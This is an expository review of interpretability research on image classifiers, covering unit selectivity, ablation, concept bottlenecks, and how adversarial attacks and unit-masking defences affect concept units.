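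(They set units to zero because, in their CIFAR-10 networks, this did less damage than fixing them at their average value. Li and Janson found the opposite in a language model, so the gentler replacement seems to depend on the network.)

### Counting the damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that average accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. Removing the bed detector in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but only from 50.6% to 50.4% over all 365 classes. Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

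Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, since one class out of 365 will always do badly by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues did the same for random mixtures of units, made as in the 2017 rotation experiment, deleting a mixture did less damage to its worst-hit class. They also found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

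The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but it reduces accuracy more on the class each unit affects most. A unit's class selectivity predicted the size of this largest drop better than how well the unit matched a concept, probably because concept units tend to contribute to several classes.

Concept scores were just as good as selectivity at predicting which class would lose most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction using the units of three AlexNets, then tested it on two other AlexNets. It was right for 38.7% of units when it used concept scores and 38.1% when it used selectivity, a difference of three units in 512. Choosing a class at random would be right about 0.3% of the time.

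This is good evidence that trained networks use their selective units. But as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues, ablation can't show whether selectivity is beneficial. The rest of the network learned its weights with the ablated unit in place, so removing the unit may harm performance even if a network without selective units would have done equally well.

### Raising and lowering selectivity during training

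To get around this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training itself. They added a term to the error measure that training tries to reduce:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity.

The mean covers the units of every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective. Training pushes selectivity down when α is negative and up when it is positive. The table shows results averaged over 20 training runs of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

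| α | Mean selectivity | Response to preferred class, relative to the others, at that selectivity | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 2.1 times as strong | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | about the same as at 0 |
| +5 | higher than at 0 | – | about 25% |

Ordinary training therefore produced more selectivity than was good for this network. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity brought no gain, but a ResNet-20 could lose 60% of it with no effect on accuracy, and about 95% with a drop of around two points. In a network similar to VGG-16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy significantly, even at the weakest setting. The laboratory's blog (Meta AI, 2020) compares selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it.

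A network could satisfy the new loss term without losing its selective signals, by moving them from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. On average, this maximum fell as the penalty on selectivity increased, so the network had not simply moved its selective signals into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Class information was probably still available in mixtures of units in these layers, where dissection finds most object detectors.

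*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* uses these experiments to argue that the selectivity found by network dissection isn't needed for good performance. That seems right for class selectivity in small networks, but the inference from classes to concepts is weak. Pushing units to respond to only one class would discourage a unit that several classes share, such as a tree detector. Performance may therefore collapse at α = +5 because the network loses shared concepts, rather than because its units represent clear ones.

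The results may also depend on the size of the task. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, applied the same term to the early and intermediate layers of a ResNet-50 trained on full ImageNet. Selectivity in these layers normally rises sharply in the first few passes through the data and then falls. Training against selectivity from the start made the networks significantly less accurate, but doing so only after five passes had little effect. Selective units therefore seem to help such a network early in training, after which most of the network can do without them.

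Selectivity stayed high in the last group of layers, unlike in the earlier ones. Removing the most selective units there did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, while in the earlier layers removing random units always did more damage. Negative results on selectivity from early layers are therefore a poor guide to the late units that people usually want to edit.

### Opposite effects on corruption and attack

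In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether class selectivity makes networks more robust. They tested robustness to corruption on Tiny ImageNet-C and CIFAR10-C, the counterparts of ImageNet-C for the smaller Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR10 datasets.

Lowering selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. The ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C rose from 13.5% with ordinary training to 17% at α = −2. It improved on all 15 types of corruption, and a ResNet-50 improved on 14 of them. On CIFAR10-C, a ResNet-20 improved on 14 of 19 types. Small increases in selectivity had no effect, but larger ones reduced accuracy, most sharply on CIFAR10-C.

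Part of the gain could come from better accuracy on clean images. An earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), allowed for this by dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. The ratio still improved for 12 of the 15 types of corruption on Tiny ImageNet-C and 15 of the 19 on CIFAR10-C. Better clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain all of the gain, but even the best ResNet-18 misclassified five out of six corrupted images.

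Leavitt and Morcos tested the networks under adversarial attack, using the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and a stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step many times. Under weak attacks, the low-selectivity networks were still more accurate, as they had been on clean images, but as the attacks grew stronger, the more selective networks overtook them. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, evidently by mistake.) The pattern was less regular for the most selective ResNet-20s, whose accuracy was already poor on clean images.

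Making a network robust also changed its selectivity. Training on PGD-attacked images raised selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it more. Training with AugMix, which mixes distorted versions of each image, lowered it slightly.

Leavitt and Morcos explain the reversal by how units react to small changes in the image. In a low-selectivity network, most units react fairly consistently to most images. The effects of random corruption may partly cancel out across many units, but an attacker can rely on those units to respond to a deliberate change. In a high-selectivity network, a unit's sensitivity varies more from image to image, so an attacker can rely on it less. Measurements support parts of this account. Small input changes altered the output of low-selectivity networks more, and attacks disturbed the early layers along many more independent directions than corruption did. These associations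 don't show that the extra directions cause the vulnerability.

Accuracy was similar at every level of selectivity on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The trade-off between robustness to corruption and robustness to attack therefore doesn't extend to every kind of difficult image. The researchers caution that their results may not apply beyond convolutional image classifiers.

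### Training units to respond consistently

Class selectivity doesn't show whether a "bird head" unit still responds to bird heads in a deliberately altered image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) tested this with ten altered versions of each ImageNet validation image, 500,000 in total. The alterations were designed to fool an AlexNet, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 at the same time.

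Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads in ordinary photographs. In photographs altered to fool the network, it fired for various objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not for actual birds. Dong and colleagues conclude that such units never truly detected objects. That conclusion is too strong, because an attack has to act through the layers before the output and is therefore likely to disturb units that help to recognise birds. The result shows that an attacker can fool the unit, which may still detect bird heads well in ordinary photographs.

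To make the units more consistent, the researchers retrained the networks with the loss

½ ℓ(f(x), y) + ½ ℓ(f(x*), y) + 0.1 ‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖².

Here x is a photograph, x* its attacked version, y the true label, f the classifier, ℓ the classification error and φ the output of the last convolutional layer. The first two terms penalise errors on the two versions, and the third penalises differences between their activations. After retraining, the original and attacked photographs that most activated a unit showed similar things.

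The table gives accuracy before and after retraining. The one-step attack changes each pixel value by 1 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network | Ordinary images | The 500,000 altered images | One-step attack, size 1 | One-step attack, size 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 54.5% → 49.9% | 0.3% → 41.4% | 9.0% → 21.2% | 0.4% → 3.8% |
| VGG-16 | 68.2% → 62.8% | 0.3% → 45.7% | 15.1% → 47.7% | 2.0% → 10.2% |
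| ResNet-18 | 66.4% → 64.2% | 0.02% → 46.4% | 4.4% → 20.7% | 0.6% → 3.6% |

The gains on the altered images are large but overstate the retrained networks' robustness, because Dong and colleagues designed those images to fool the original networks rather than the retrained ones. Against a new one-step attack of size 5, the retrained networks were right at most a tenth of the time. The evidence that the units became more consistent comes from the same 500,000 images, so it may not hold against a new attack either.

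The comparison is only with the original networks, so it can't separate the effect of consistent units from that of training on attacked images, which improves robustness by itself. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The clearer units did help people diagnose errors. In one example, the retrained VGG-16 labelled an altered photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van. The units that most influenced that answer included a bird detector, which is odd evidence for a van and a sign that something is wrong with the image.

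### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is designed to have one unit per concept. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, such as "red crown" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from that list. Dissection isn't needed to discover what these units represent, because their meanings are chosen in advance. A person can read the list, correct a mistake and see how the predicted class changes.

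Earlier studies disagreed about whether this makes a classifier more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, suspected that the studies had tested different things. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck built on the same pretrained network, and used an image generator to change the input in two ways:

- A geometric change adds noise to the generator's internal code for a picture, which alters the picture gradually.
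- A semantic change switches some of the picture's concepts on or off, such as a bird's colouring, before the generator draws it.

On pictures of 200 bird species, described by 15 concepts, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the standard model at every strength of both kinds of change. After correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were switched. On RIVAL-10, an easier task with ten classes and 18 concepts, both models changed their answers very rarely, if at all.

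Under deliberate attacks, the bottleneck model was more robust when the attacker altered the generator's internal code, but less robust when the attacker altered the concepts. This makes sense if the bottleneck filters out variation that its concepts don't describe and bases its answer entirely on those concepts.

Adding concepts did not reliably help. With 27 concepts on RIVAL-10, the largest semantic change altered 9.29% of the bottleneck model's answers and 9.42% of the standard model's. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%, so the bottleneck model went from slightly more stable than the standard model to less stable.

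All these tests used generated pictures on which the two models initially agreed, and treated the shared answer as correct, so they measure whether an answer is stable rather than whether it is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that models trained with a bottleneck from the beginning might behave differently.

A bottleneck's concepts can be stable without its answers being accurate, because a model can give the same explanation for the same wrong answer. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the concepts a model reports for clean and corrupted versions of an image. The overlap, measured as the number of concepts in both lists divided by the number in at least one list, stayed above 0.7 even under the most severe corruption in CIFAR-100-C. This was about 0.35 higher than for an earlier type of bottleneck, which suggests that a bottleneck's design matters a great deal for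 the stability of its explanations.

In the selectivity experiments, the effect on robustness depended on the disturbance. Networks that spread class information over many units were more robust to noise and blur, while networks that concentrated it were more robust to adversarial attacks but less accurate on ordinary images. These experiments don't show whether interpretable units improve robustness, because none of them measured robustness after changing only how well units match concepts. Until a study does, interpretable units are a reasonable aim for inspecting or correcting a classifier, but they don't replace training and testing it against the disturbances it will face.

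## How do adversarial attacks change concept units, and does masking units defend against them?

To change a classifier's answer, an adversarial attack on the pixels must also change activations inside the network, so dissection can show which labelled units it affects. If those units are few and predictable, masking some of them might block the attack. The most thoroughly tested defence of this kind adds roughly one to two percentage points of accuracy under strong attacks, and control experiments in the same study cast doubt on part of that gain.

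### Which units does an attack change?

In 2020, Bau and colleagues attacked their VGG-16 scene classifier with the C&W attack (named after Carlini and Wagner), which searches for a small change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. They made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom, although the altered photograph looked unchanged. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these things. Across 1,000 images attacked towards various wrong classes, the units that changed most were those most important to the true class and the target class.

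An attack that has to lower the score for "ski resort" is likely to act on the units that the score depends on, so changes in those units are not very surprising. The more informative result is that the change was concentrated, since the attack could have shifted hundreds of units slightly instead.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, tested whether the units that attacks change most are also the ones that match concepts well. They attacked the Broden images with PGD, the repeated-step attack, and measured the sensitivity of each unit k in a ResNet-152 as

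v(k) = E‖M_k(x) − M_k(x′)‖₂,

where M_k(x) is the unit's mask on the original image and M_k(x′) its mask on the attacked one. A unit is sensitive if the attack moves, adds or removes much of its active region. In each of four layers, the researchers compared the IoU scores of the 10 to 100 most sensitive units with those of randomly chosen units. The sensitive units scored higher in most comparisons (p < 0.05), most clearly in the two later layers.

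The p-values show that the link is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. Xu and colleagues summarised each unit by its average IoU over all concepts rather than by its best match. A unit that overlaps slightly with many concepts can score well on this measure, so the result is weaker evidence about clear concept detectors than it first appears.

Their individual examples are much like the ski resort example. When an attack turned "table lamp" into "studio couch", a late-layer unit for lamps responded less and one for sofas responded more. An early-layer unit for the colour orange also responded less, which the researchers connect with lamplight. When an attack turned "airliner" into "seashore", a unit for blue stayed active, presumably because sky and sea are both blue.

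Suppressing the true class is usually not enough for an attack to produce the label it targets. In one test, Xu and colleagues allowed an attack to alter only the parts of a picture that supported its true label, "flatworm". The attack had to distort some regions far more than an unrestricted attack did to get the answer "knot" (a maximum of 1.2 compared with 0.25), because the evidence for a knot had to come from other parts of the picture.

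Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, compared successful attacks with failed ones on five CIFAR-10 networks that had already gone through some form of adversarial training. They ranked the units by their importance to each class. The table shows how 50 steps of PGD changed the average activation of the important units. Each network is named after its training method.

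| Network | Successful attack: units for the true class | Successful attack: units for the wrong answer | Failed attack: units for the true class | Failed attack: units for other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | −17.8% | +15.8% | −51.0% | −19.9% |
| NuAT | −62.7% | +56.9% | −84.8% | −6.6% |
| OAAT | −21.5% | +20.3% | −52.4% | −14.4% |
| DAJAT | −44.8% | +46.6% | −39.8% | +5.1% |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8% | +23.3% | −13.4% | +13.4% |

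Successful attacks shifted activation from the units of the true class to those of the wrong answer. All other units changed by less than 0.3% on average. But failed attacks also lowered the units of the true class, and in three of the five networks they lowered them more than successful attacks did. The clearer difference is the rise in the units of one particular wrong class. (Kulkarni and Weng write that failed attacks lower all activations, but in their own results this is true of only three networks.)

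Some of this is true by definition, because the network outputs "dog" only if the dog score is highest, and the dog units contribute to that score. Still, a possible defence is to stop the units of other classes from becoming more active.

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found a related effect for handwritten digits, using networks with separate on/off gates. It measured how much the gates that one digit opens overlap with those that another digit opens. For the digit 0, the average overlap with the other nine digits rose from 72% on original images to 82% on attacked ones, but only from 77% to 81% in an adversarially trained network. Attacks therefore make the classes look more alike inside the network, and adversarial training limits this effect.

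### Misleading a classifier with pasted objects

Mu and Andreas used units' labels to design visible changes, which they call "copy-paste" adversarial examples; nobody could design the invisible changes this way. In their ResNet-18 scene classifier, the weight between a last-layer unit and a class shows how much the unit counts towards that class. They looked for units with a large weight whose formula included something odd for the scene, then edited a photograph to match.

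One unit that counts towards "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Making the water in a photograph blue changed the classifier's answer to "grotto". Another unit counts towards "clean room", the dust-free kind found in laboratories, but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". A third edit changed the answer from "street" to "fire escape".

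The same pictures were tested on an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, all trained on the same scenes. The blue water misled many of the networks, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. The igloo misled only the ResNet-18, so it seems to exploit a quirk of that network. The pasted object's size and position also matter. If the object is too small, the network keeps its original answer. The igloo worked quite reliably across sizes and positions, but the street picture was less reliable.

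This is a good demonstration that a unit's formula can predict a mistake. The igloo picture produced the wrong answer that the formula predicted, which is unlikely to happen by chance with 365 classes. But Mu and Andreas show only a few successful cases and give no success rate. A fairer test would be to write down the expected mistake for each of a hundred units in advance, and also to paste in objects that aren't in the formulas.

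### A first attempt at masking

If attacks mostly act on a few sensitive units, the simplest defence is to set those units permanently to zero. Xu and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment. They masked ten units in the last group of layers that were both sensitive to attacks and interpretable, and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD.

| Units masked | Ordinary images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
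| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| 10 at random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 sensitive and interpretable | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |

After 100 steps, masking the chosen units more than doubled accuracy on attacked images but lowered it by 2.3 points on ordinary images. The random control rules out the explanation that masking any ten units would help.

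However, accuracy with the chosen mask was still falling between 50 and 100 steps, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. PGD is also only one kind of attack, and defences often look strong against it but fail against others. The experiment also doesn't separate the two reasons for choosing a unit, sensitivity and label quality. Masking ten sensitive units with poor labels might have worked just as well, and without that comparison we can learn little about concepts from the result.

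### How Interpretability-Guided Defense works

Masking the same ten units for every image is crude, because which units an attack activates more strongly depends on the wrong class it produces. Kulkarni and Weng's Interpretability-Guided Defense chooses the units to mask separately for each image, without retraining the network. It keeps the units that matter to the class the image seems to show and zeroes the rest, including those an attack would need to activate.

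The method first ranks the units of one layer by their importance to each class. Kulkarni and Weng offer two ways to do this. The leave-one-out ranking masks one unit at a time and records how far the class score falls:

Δ_c(j) = E[f_c(x) − f_c^(j)(x)].

Here f_c(x) is the score for class c, f_c^(j)(x) is the score with unit j set to zero, and the average is over images of class c. Bau and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to find the ski-resort units, but they measured accuracy instead of the score.

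The other ranking adapts CLIP-Dissect, the labelling method that matches units to words. It replaces the list of candidate words with the names of the classes. CLIP scores how well each class name c fits each image x_i,

P(i, c) = E_I(x_i) · E_T(c),

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text networks. The importance of unit j to class c is then the similarity between the unit's activations across the images and the scores P(·, c), computed with the same formula as in CLIP-Dissect. For 512 units this takes about 2 minutes, compared with 28 for leave-one-out. Both rankings use the training images, though a tenth of them is enough to produce a gain.

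From the ranking, the method builds a table m with one row per unit and one column per class. An entry is 1 if the unit is among the top k for that class and 0 otherwise. Each new image x then goes through the network twice. The first pass adds random noise v to the image and produces a provisional label,

ŷ = softmax(f(x + v)/τ).

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the small temperature τ = 0.01 gives nearly all the probability to the leading class. The noise has a standard deviation of half the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel. The second pass uses the original image but multiplies the layer's activations A(x) by the mask for the provisional label:

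ŷ′ = h(mŷ · A(x)),

where h is the rest of the network. The method masks the last layer before the class scores, because masking earlier layers damages the features that later ones build on.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the layer has five units, the classes are cat and dog, and k = 2. Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so removing a unit lowers the score by the unit's weight times its activation.

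| Unit | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Mean activation on cats | Mean activation on dogs | Fall in cat score | Fall in dog score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The method keeps units 1 and 3 for cats and units 2 and 5 for dogs. An average cat photograph scores 5.5 for cat and 1.5 for dog. An attacker alters the photograph so that the activations of units 1 to 5 become 2, 1.5, 1, 1 and 2. The cat score falls to 3.5, the dog score rises to 4, and the undefended network classifies the photograph as a dog.

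Suppose the noise in the first pass happens to put cat ahead again, by 3.8 to 3.7. Dividing by τ turns the gap of 0.1 into 10, so "cat" gets a probability of 99.995%. The second pass keeps only units 1 and 3, which gives 3 for cat and 0 for dog, and the defended network predicts "cat". If dog had scored higher in the first pass, the second pass would have kept units 2 and 5, and the network would have predicted "dog" by 3.5 to 0.

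In this example the second pass confirms the provisional label. Real networks are less clear-cut, but Kulkarni and Weng agree that the defence doesn't help when the provisional label is wrong. The noise is meant to make that label harder to attack.

### How much accuracy does it gain?

Whether masking units works as a defence depends on the attack. Kulkarni and Weng first used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks run in turn. They also built a tougher test of nine attacks, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine. Three of these attacks act on the defended network. The other six use the undefended network to create the altered image, then try it on the defended one. These transferred attacks exploit the defence's reliance on a provisional label, which is likely to be wrong when an image fools the original network.

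The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the same networks without the defence.

| Dataset | Networks tested | AutoAttack, leave-one-out | AutoAttack, CLIP ranking | Worst case of nine, leave-one-out | Worst case of nine, CLIP ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

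The headline gains of 2.6, 4.9 and 2.8 points are for leave-one-out under AutoAttack. The worst-case gains are much smaller, and they are the ones that matter, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works. On ImageNet, a gain of 0.9 points is about 43 of the 5,000 test images.

Kulkarni and Weng report a worst-case accuracy of 57.88% for the TRADES-AWP network with leave-one-out, a gain of 1.76 points. This figure can't be right as it stands, because one of the nine attacks alone lowers accuracy to 57.32%, and worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that. Either one number is a misprint or they come from different runs. If the 57.32% is correct, the gain is at most 1.2 points, and the average gain on CIFAR-10 falls from 1.5 to about 1.4 points.

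The gap between the two tests is far wider for some earlier defences. CAAA, which adds a counter-perturbation to each image, raised the TRADES-AWP network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 75.7%, but the network's worst-case accuracy with CAAA was 56.1%, no better than without it. Interpretability-Guided Defense was the only one of the four defences compared that improved worst-case accuracy for all three networks.

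The defence runs the network twice, which doubles the time per image, while CAAA takes eight times as long as a single pass. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it fell by about 1.5 points with the CLIP ranking and didn't fall with leave-one-out. On one network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about three points for the worst class and two for the best, so the gain didn't come only from the easy classes.

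### What do the controls show?

Kulkarni and Weng switched parts of the defence on and off in the TRADES-AWP network, keeping 50 of the layer's 640 units for each class.

| Units kept in the second pass | Noise in the first pass | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | – | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| No second pass | yes | 84.93% | 56.19% | 56.14% |
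| 50 at random | no | 85.23% | 56.14% | 56.12% |
| 50 at random | yes | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Top 50, CLIP ranking | no | 85.09% | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| Top 50, CLIP ranking | yes | 84.98% | 60.26% | 57.46% |
| Top 50, leave-one-out | no | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Top 50, leave-one-out | yes | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Combining noise with masks on well-chosen units raises the worst-case figure. Noise alone does not, and neither do random masks, with or without noise, so the choice of units matters.

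Without noise, masking units by the CLIP ranking raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.8 points but left worst-case accuracy unchanged. At least for this version, the whole gain under AutoAttack came from the attack failing to find changes that would have fooled the defended network, not from the network being more robust.

The same may be true of part of the gain with noise. An attacker who can see the whole defence should do at least as well as one who sees only the undefended network. Yet the attacks on the complete defence were weaker than the transferred ones. For the CLIP ranking, AutoAttack on the defended network left 60.3% accuracy, while the strongest transferred attack left 57.5%. The low temperature could explain this, because it makes the provisional label change almost abruptly from one class to another. An attacker then learns little from gradients about how to flip the label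 unless two classes are nearly tied.

Kulkarni and Weng checked for this problem, called gradient masking. An attack that uses only the network's outputs was weaker than AutoAttack, and accuracy fell to almost zero when they allowed much larger changes to the image. Both results suggest the gradients are still useful. But a stronger version of AutoAttack, with more steps and restarts, reduced the gain of the CLIP version on the DAJAT ResNet-18 from 2.3 to 1.4 points. This extra loss of accuracy, which they call marginal, is about 40% of the gain.

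Another of the nine attacks, RayS, searches for the boundary between classes using only the network's predicted labels. It lowered the undefended DAJAT network's accuracy from 85.7% to 59.9%, but the defended network's only from 85.1% to 85.0%. This is probably because fresh noise on every query disrupted the search, rather than because masking made the network that much more robust.

The nine attacks also omit transfer from the original network with noise, which supplies the provisional label. All six transferred attacks target that network without noise. An attacker could create a change that reliably fools the noisy first pass, then use it against the full defence. Attacks reduced the accuracy of the control with noise and no second pass to 56.14%, which suggests that this would work. Some of those changes might fail under a new draw of noise, but if most succeeded, nearly all of the 1.3-point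 gain in the CLIP version would disappear.

### Do concepts play any part?

Despite its name, the defence doesn't use concepts such as fur, wheels or wings: the leave-one-out ranking uses no words, and the CLIP ranking uses only class names. On CIFAR-10 the two rankings did about equally well in the worst case, and on the other datasets leave-one-out did better. The results therefore support keeping class-specific units, but they don't show that knowing what a unit detects improves robustness. The support for class-specific units fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that more selective networks withstand strong attacks better.

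Computing the leave-one-out ranking in a ResNet doesn't require masking any units, because only an averaging step and one weighted sum lie between the masked layer and the class scores. As in the cat and dog example, the fall in the score is the unit's weight multiplied by its average activation.

With many classes, the units the method keeps are not very specific to any one class either. On ImageNet it keeps 750 of 2,048 units for each of 1,000 classes, so the average unit is kept for about 366 classes. On CIFAR-10 it keeps 50 units for each of ten classes, so the classes have little need to share units.

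A researcher could test whether concepts help by keeping the units whose dissection labels belong to the provisional class, such as "wing" and "beak" for a bird, and comparing the result with leave-one-out. If this worked as well as leave-one-out, the labels would at least be a useful guide to which units to keep.

Most of the robustness in these experiments comes from adversarial training. All the networks Kulkarni and Weng used were already adversarially trained, and they scored 50% to 58% in the worst case on CIFAR-10 before the defence was added. The masks add one or two percentage points. Of the researchers discussed here, only Xu and colleagues masked a network without relying on adversarial training, in a small PGD experiment, so there is little reason to expect masking to replace adversarial training.

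### What has later work added?

A retest gives more reason for caution about suppressing units. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several modules that are inserted into a network and trained with it. Two of them, CAS and CIFS, both from 2021, identify units that carry misleading signals and suppress them separately for each image. The table shows results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including those for the paper's own module, A3.

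| Module | Ordinary images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Compared with the plain network, CAS and CIFS improve accuracy under PGD but slightly reduce it under AutoAttack, by about a point on CIFAR-100. Unlike in Interpretability-Guided Defense, training determines which units they suppress. In all three methods, a gain against one attack shrinks or disappears under a stronger test.

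A3 rescales units instead of removing them. For each image, a small trained component flags some of the units. If s₁ is the total activation of all units and s₂ that of the flagged ones, the module computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

The module then multiplies the flagged units by 1 − f and the others by f. If the total is 1,000 and the flagged units account for half of it, f is about 0.9. The flagged units then keep 10% of their activation and the others keep 90%, which is close to a soft mask. During training, the module also produces a version with the flagged units amplified, and the network learns to perform better when these units are weakened than when they are amplified.

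A3 gains 3.0 points under AutoAttack, more than the other modules that Gonçalves and colleagues tested on this network. It gains 9.5 points under PGD, so PGD again overstates the improvement. A3 continues the idea of suppressing units, but its flagging component learns from the training loss and does not label the units.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) proposes NeuroShield-ViT, a defence for vision transformers that manipulates selected neurons, mainly in the early layers, whereas Kulkarni and Weng had to mask the last layer to preserve accuracy. NeuroShield-ViT avoids extensive retraining but is very sensitive to its settings. In parameter tests, its ImageNet accuracy was 68% with one combination and 16% with another.

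Standards for testing such defences have also become clearer. *ATAC* (2025) introduces a defence that corrects CLIP's answers at test time, and evaluates it against two attacks designed to defeat it. One alters the image so that it triggers the correction but CLIP still answers wrongly. Both attacks have full access to the defence, including its thresholds and step sizes, and reduce its accuracy more than ordinary PGD does.

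Nobody else seems to have published an attack on Interpretability-Guided Defense or a replication of its results. An attack on the noisy first pass would be a good start, since it needs only the original network, random noise and Kulkarni and Weng's released code.

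## Can deleting units stop a classifier relying on misleading cues?

A misleading cue is an easier target than an adversarial attack because it stays the same from image to image. If a few units detect the water behind waterbirds, someone could find them once and delete them, leaving the rest of the classifier unchanged. In the most direct test, deleting labelled units recovered between a quarter and a half of the accuracy lost to a misleading cue. Methods that retrain or reweight part of the network have larger reported gains, but most need extra information about which images contain the cue.

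### Deleting units that respond to text

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, their method for describing units in phrases, to edit a classifier that had learned to rely on text in images. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on images and text could mistake an apple for an iPod if someone wrote "iPod" on it. To create a similar weakness, Hernandez and colleagues took 1,000 training images from each of ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of them. They trained a new ResNet-18 on these images, holding out a tenth for validation.

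Every one of the 1,000 test images carried a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without text. The misleading text therefore cost 11.1 percentage points. The researchers then edited the network in three steps:

1. MILAN described 1,024 units, and the researchers selected the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".
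2. They removed each of these units by itself and recorded how far accuracy fell on the validation images.
3. They deleted the units one after another, starting with those that had made the least difference.

| Units deleted | Gain on images with misleading text | Share of the 11.1 points recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 text units | 4.9 points | 44% |
| 8 text units | 3.1 points | 28% |
| Units chosen in the same way but regardless of label | under 1 point | under 9% |

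The choice of 13 deletions was based on accuracy on the test images, which nobody could use for a cue they hadn't yet seen cause errors. The choice of 8 was based only on the validation images, as the largest number of deletions before validation accuracy fell and did not recover. The 3.1-point gain from 8 deletions is therefore the fairer estimate of what the method can achieve in practice. It amounts to 31 of the 1,000 test images, in a single trained network.

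The comparison with units of any label matters because removing units that a network hardly needs might improve it regardless of what they detect. That effect explains little of the gain here, so MILAN's descriptions clearly helped to find the right units to remove.

The order of deletion probably limited the gain. The validation images resemble the training images, so half of them show the correct class name. A unit that detects the name well helps the network on those images, so removing it lowers validation accuracy. The procedure therefore tends to delete the most influential text units last. Ranking the units on the half of the validation images without text would avoid this problem.

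Hernandez and colleagues also didn't measure how the edited network performs on images without text. They didn't compare deletion with retraining part of the network on the text-free half of the training images either, which would be an obvious alternative for anyone who already knows that text is the problem.

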